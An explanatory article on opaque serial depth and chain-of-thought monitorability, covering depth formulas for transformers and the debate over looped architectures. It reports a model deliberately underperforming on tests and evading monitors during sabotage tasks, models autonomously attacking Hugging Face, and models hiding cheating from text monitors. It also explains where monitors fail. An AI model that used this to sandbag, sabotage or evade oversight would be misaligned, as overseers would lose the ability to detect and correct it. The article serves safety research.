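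### Measuring how much a network can do without writing

All these tests depend on the questions researchers choose. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead examine the model's architecture to ask how long a chain of dependent operations it can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next.

They describe the model's calculation as a circuit, which here means a diagram of the entire calculation in which each gate performs one simple operation on at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. For a function f,

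depth(f) = the smallest, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit.

The size limit rules out a table of every possible question and answer, which would be shallow but impossible to build. We find the opaque serial depth by first marking the points in the calculation that people can read, such as the written tokens. We then measure the depth of the calculation that produces each marked point from the earlier ones, and take the largest of these depths.

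Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then sets the result to zero if it is negative. This takes two operations in sequence.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them and sets a negative result to zero. The multiplications can happen at the same time. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. This makes four operations in sequence.
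3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes three.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A cleverer circuit might be shallower, so 9 is an upper bound.

For full-sized models, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula. A standard transformer with L layers, internal states of d numbers and a text of S tokens has a depth of about

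L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per state and 131,072 tokens, this is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width of the states adds only 240, because adding twice as many numbers takes just one more round. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models show how slowly depth has grown with size in practice, rising from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

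Other designs would increase the depth of the 60-layer network much faster:

| Design | Opaque serial depth | With the 60-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a readable token after every pass | One pass | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers four times per token | Four passes | 20,640 |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps before writing | 1,000 passes | About 5.2 million |
| Keeps a lasting memory of internal numbers | Grows with every use of the memory | No fixed limit |

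The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if their meanings come from training on human text, as long as developers haven't added new symbols or trained the network to use old ones as a code for its internal states. They don't check whether people can follow the text, so a model's measured depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning gradually turns its English into gibberish. They accept this weakness so that a developer can calculate the depth before paying for any training.

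Some designs, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, are hard to classify. The model revises a whole passage repeatedly, passing both words and internal numbers from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary chain of thought, partly because researchers can often work out what those numbers represent. Sheffield and colleagues give it a high depth, because training on human text never gave the numbers a clear meaning. They also doubt that interpreting a network's internal numbers can fully replace readable text, especially in larger models.

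### Which reasoning has to appear in the text

Once we have a figure for a network's depth, we can check whether a task needs more consecutive operations than the network can perform without writing. Suppose every practical way of doing a task takes at least 50,000 consecutive operations. The 60-layer network can do 5,160 between tokens, so it needs at least ten stretches of internal computation, linked by at least nine written tokens. A network with a depth of 5.2 million could do the whole task without writing anything.

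Nine tokens may not tell a reader much, since they could be nine digits with no explanation of what they stand for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the related point that each readable token is a snapshot of the calculation, not an account of the method. Chains of thought usually explain more than the bound requires because models learned from people who explain their work, but this tendency could change while the depth stays the same.

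The other difficulty is that nobody can calculate a figure like the 50,000 for the smallest depth needed to deceive a customer or sabotage a program. Computer scientists do have good reason to believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved by very shallow circuits of practical size. Also, most of the 5,160 operations are rounds of addition inside matrix multiplications, so they don't amount to 5,160 steps of reasoning.

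Researchers therefore estimate the limit by experiment. They choose tasks that a model fails when it can't write out its reasoning, then try to get the model to do them without alerting a monitor that reads the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, in which models struggled to avoid detection. This suggests that when models needed the text, they couldn't easily disguise what they were using it for.

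More recent results are mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to try, it could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the depth argument, but those tasks can include difficult ones, because Astra can already solve competition problems in its head that take people about half an hour.

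Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, and a better-trained network can do more within the same limit. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and reasoning without written steps. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also make models better at controlling their chains of thought. A developer who tracks only depth would miss both changes.

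### Whether to require all computation in text

Some safety researchers want developers to avoid architectures that can reason at length without writing the reasoning down. They argued this most forcefully in September 2026, after the report that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

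Several of these critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. One extra loop might do little harm, but competitors could copy the technique and add more. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth under the ordinary design. They think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, though they have no direct evidence of its architecture. Pachocki replied that monitoring may well become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes like this one. The evidence about better base models supports him on that point, but it doesn't show that looping is harmless.

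Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for disclosure rather than a ban. A ban would need a precise limit, and nobody has shown where it should be. Under the proposal, developers would report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the figures. The outsiders might not need to see the design, because they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Developers would also publish their policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning.

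Some interpretability researchers think that requiring all computation to appear in text is the wrong goal. Even an ordinary transformer performs a huge calculation before it writes its first word, and another for every token, and a few bits of text can't record all of that. If the network has already found the answer, forcing it to write out its reasoning produces a plausible explanation that played no part in the decision. These researchers think developers should put more effort into reading internal states, because these will hold the reasoning whether or not the model writes it down.

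The premise is right, but the tools that would replace readable text can't yet do the same job. Researchers can explain parts of a network's behaviour, as the work on sparse circuits and neurons showed, but not a whole frontier model. A developer can keep the text while still working on those tools.

Supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring also reply that the text doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, as long as it helps a monitor predict what the model is doing. Suppose a model that cheats on coding tasks leaves a clear sign in the text in a quarter of the cases. The text is a poor record of the model's reasoning. But if the signs appear independently, a monitor that reads ten cases of cheating has a 94% chance of catching at least one, and the developer can then investigate the model. The same text is inadequate for stopping a single disastrous action, because the monitor would miss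 it three times out of four. The signs also may not be independent if the model has learned to hide its cheating.

Anwar and colleagues aim for this weaker property with the reward described earlier. They tested it on models whose text had become less useful after training against a monitor or on specially written documents, and monitorability improved in both cases. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without this damage. But text can be informative about an output without revealing its cause. For example, "I will refuse this applicant" predicts the decision perfectly but doesn't reveal that it was based on the applicant's postcode.

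*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to publish separate measures of the text's naturalness, its faithfulness, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text helps the monitors. Each measure has been reported by at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of these companies has reported all four.

The right check depends on how much reasoning the behaviour needs. If the model can't carry out a long plan without writing, keeping the opaque serial depth low and reading the text gives real protection. If the model makes a quick judgement, such as refusing a loan because of a postcode, no restriction on the architecture will make that reason appear in the text. The developer can instead change the postcode and see whether the decision changes, or look for the postcode's influence inside the network. As models learn to do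 more without writing, a growing share of their behaviour will need this second kind of check.
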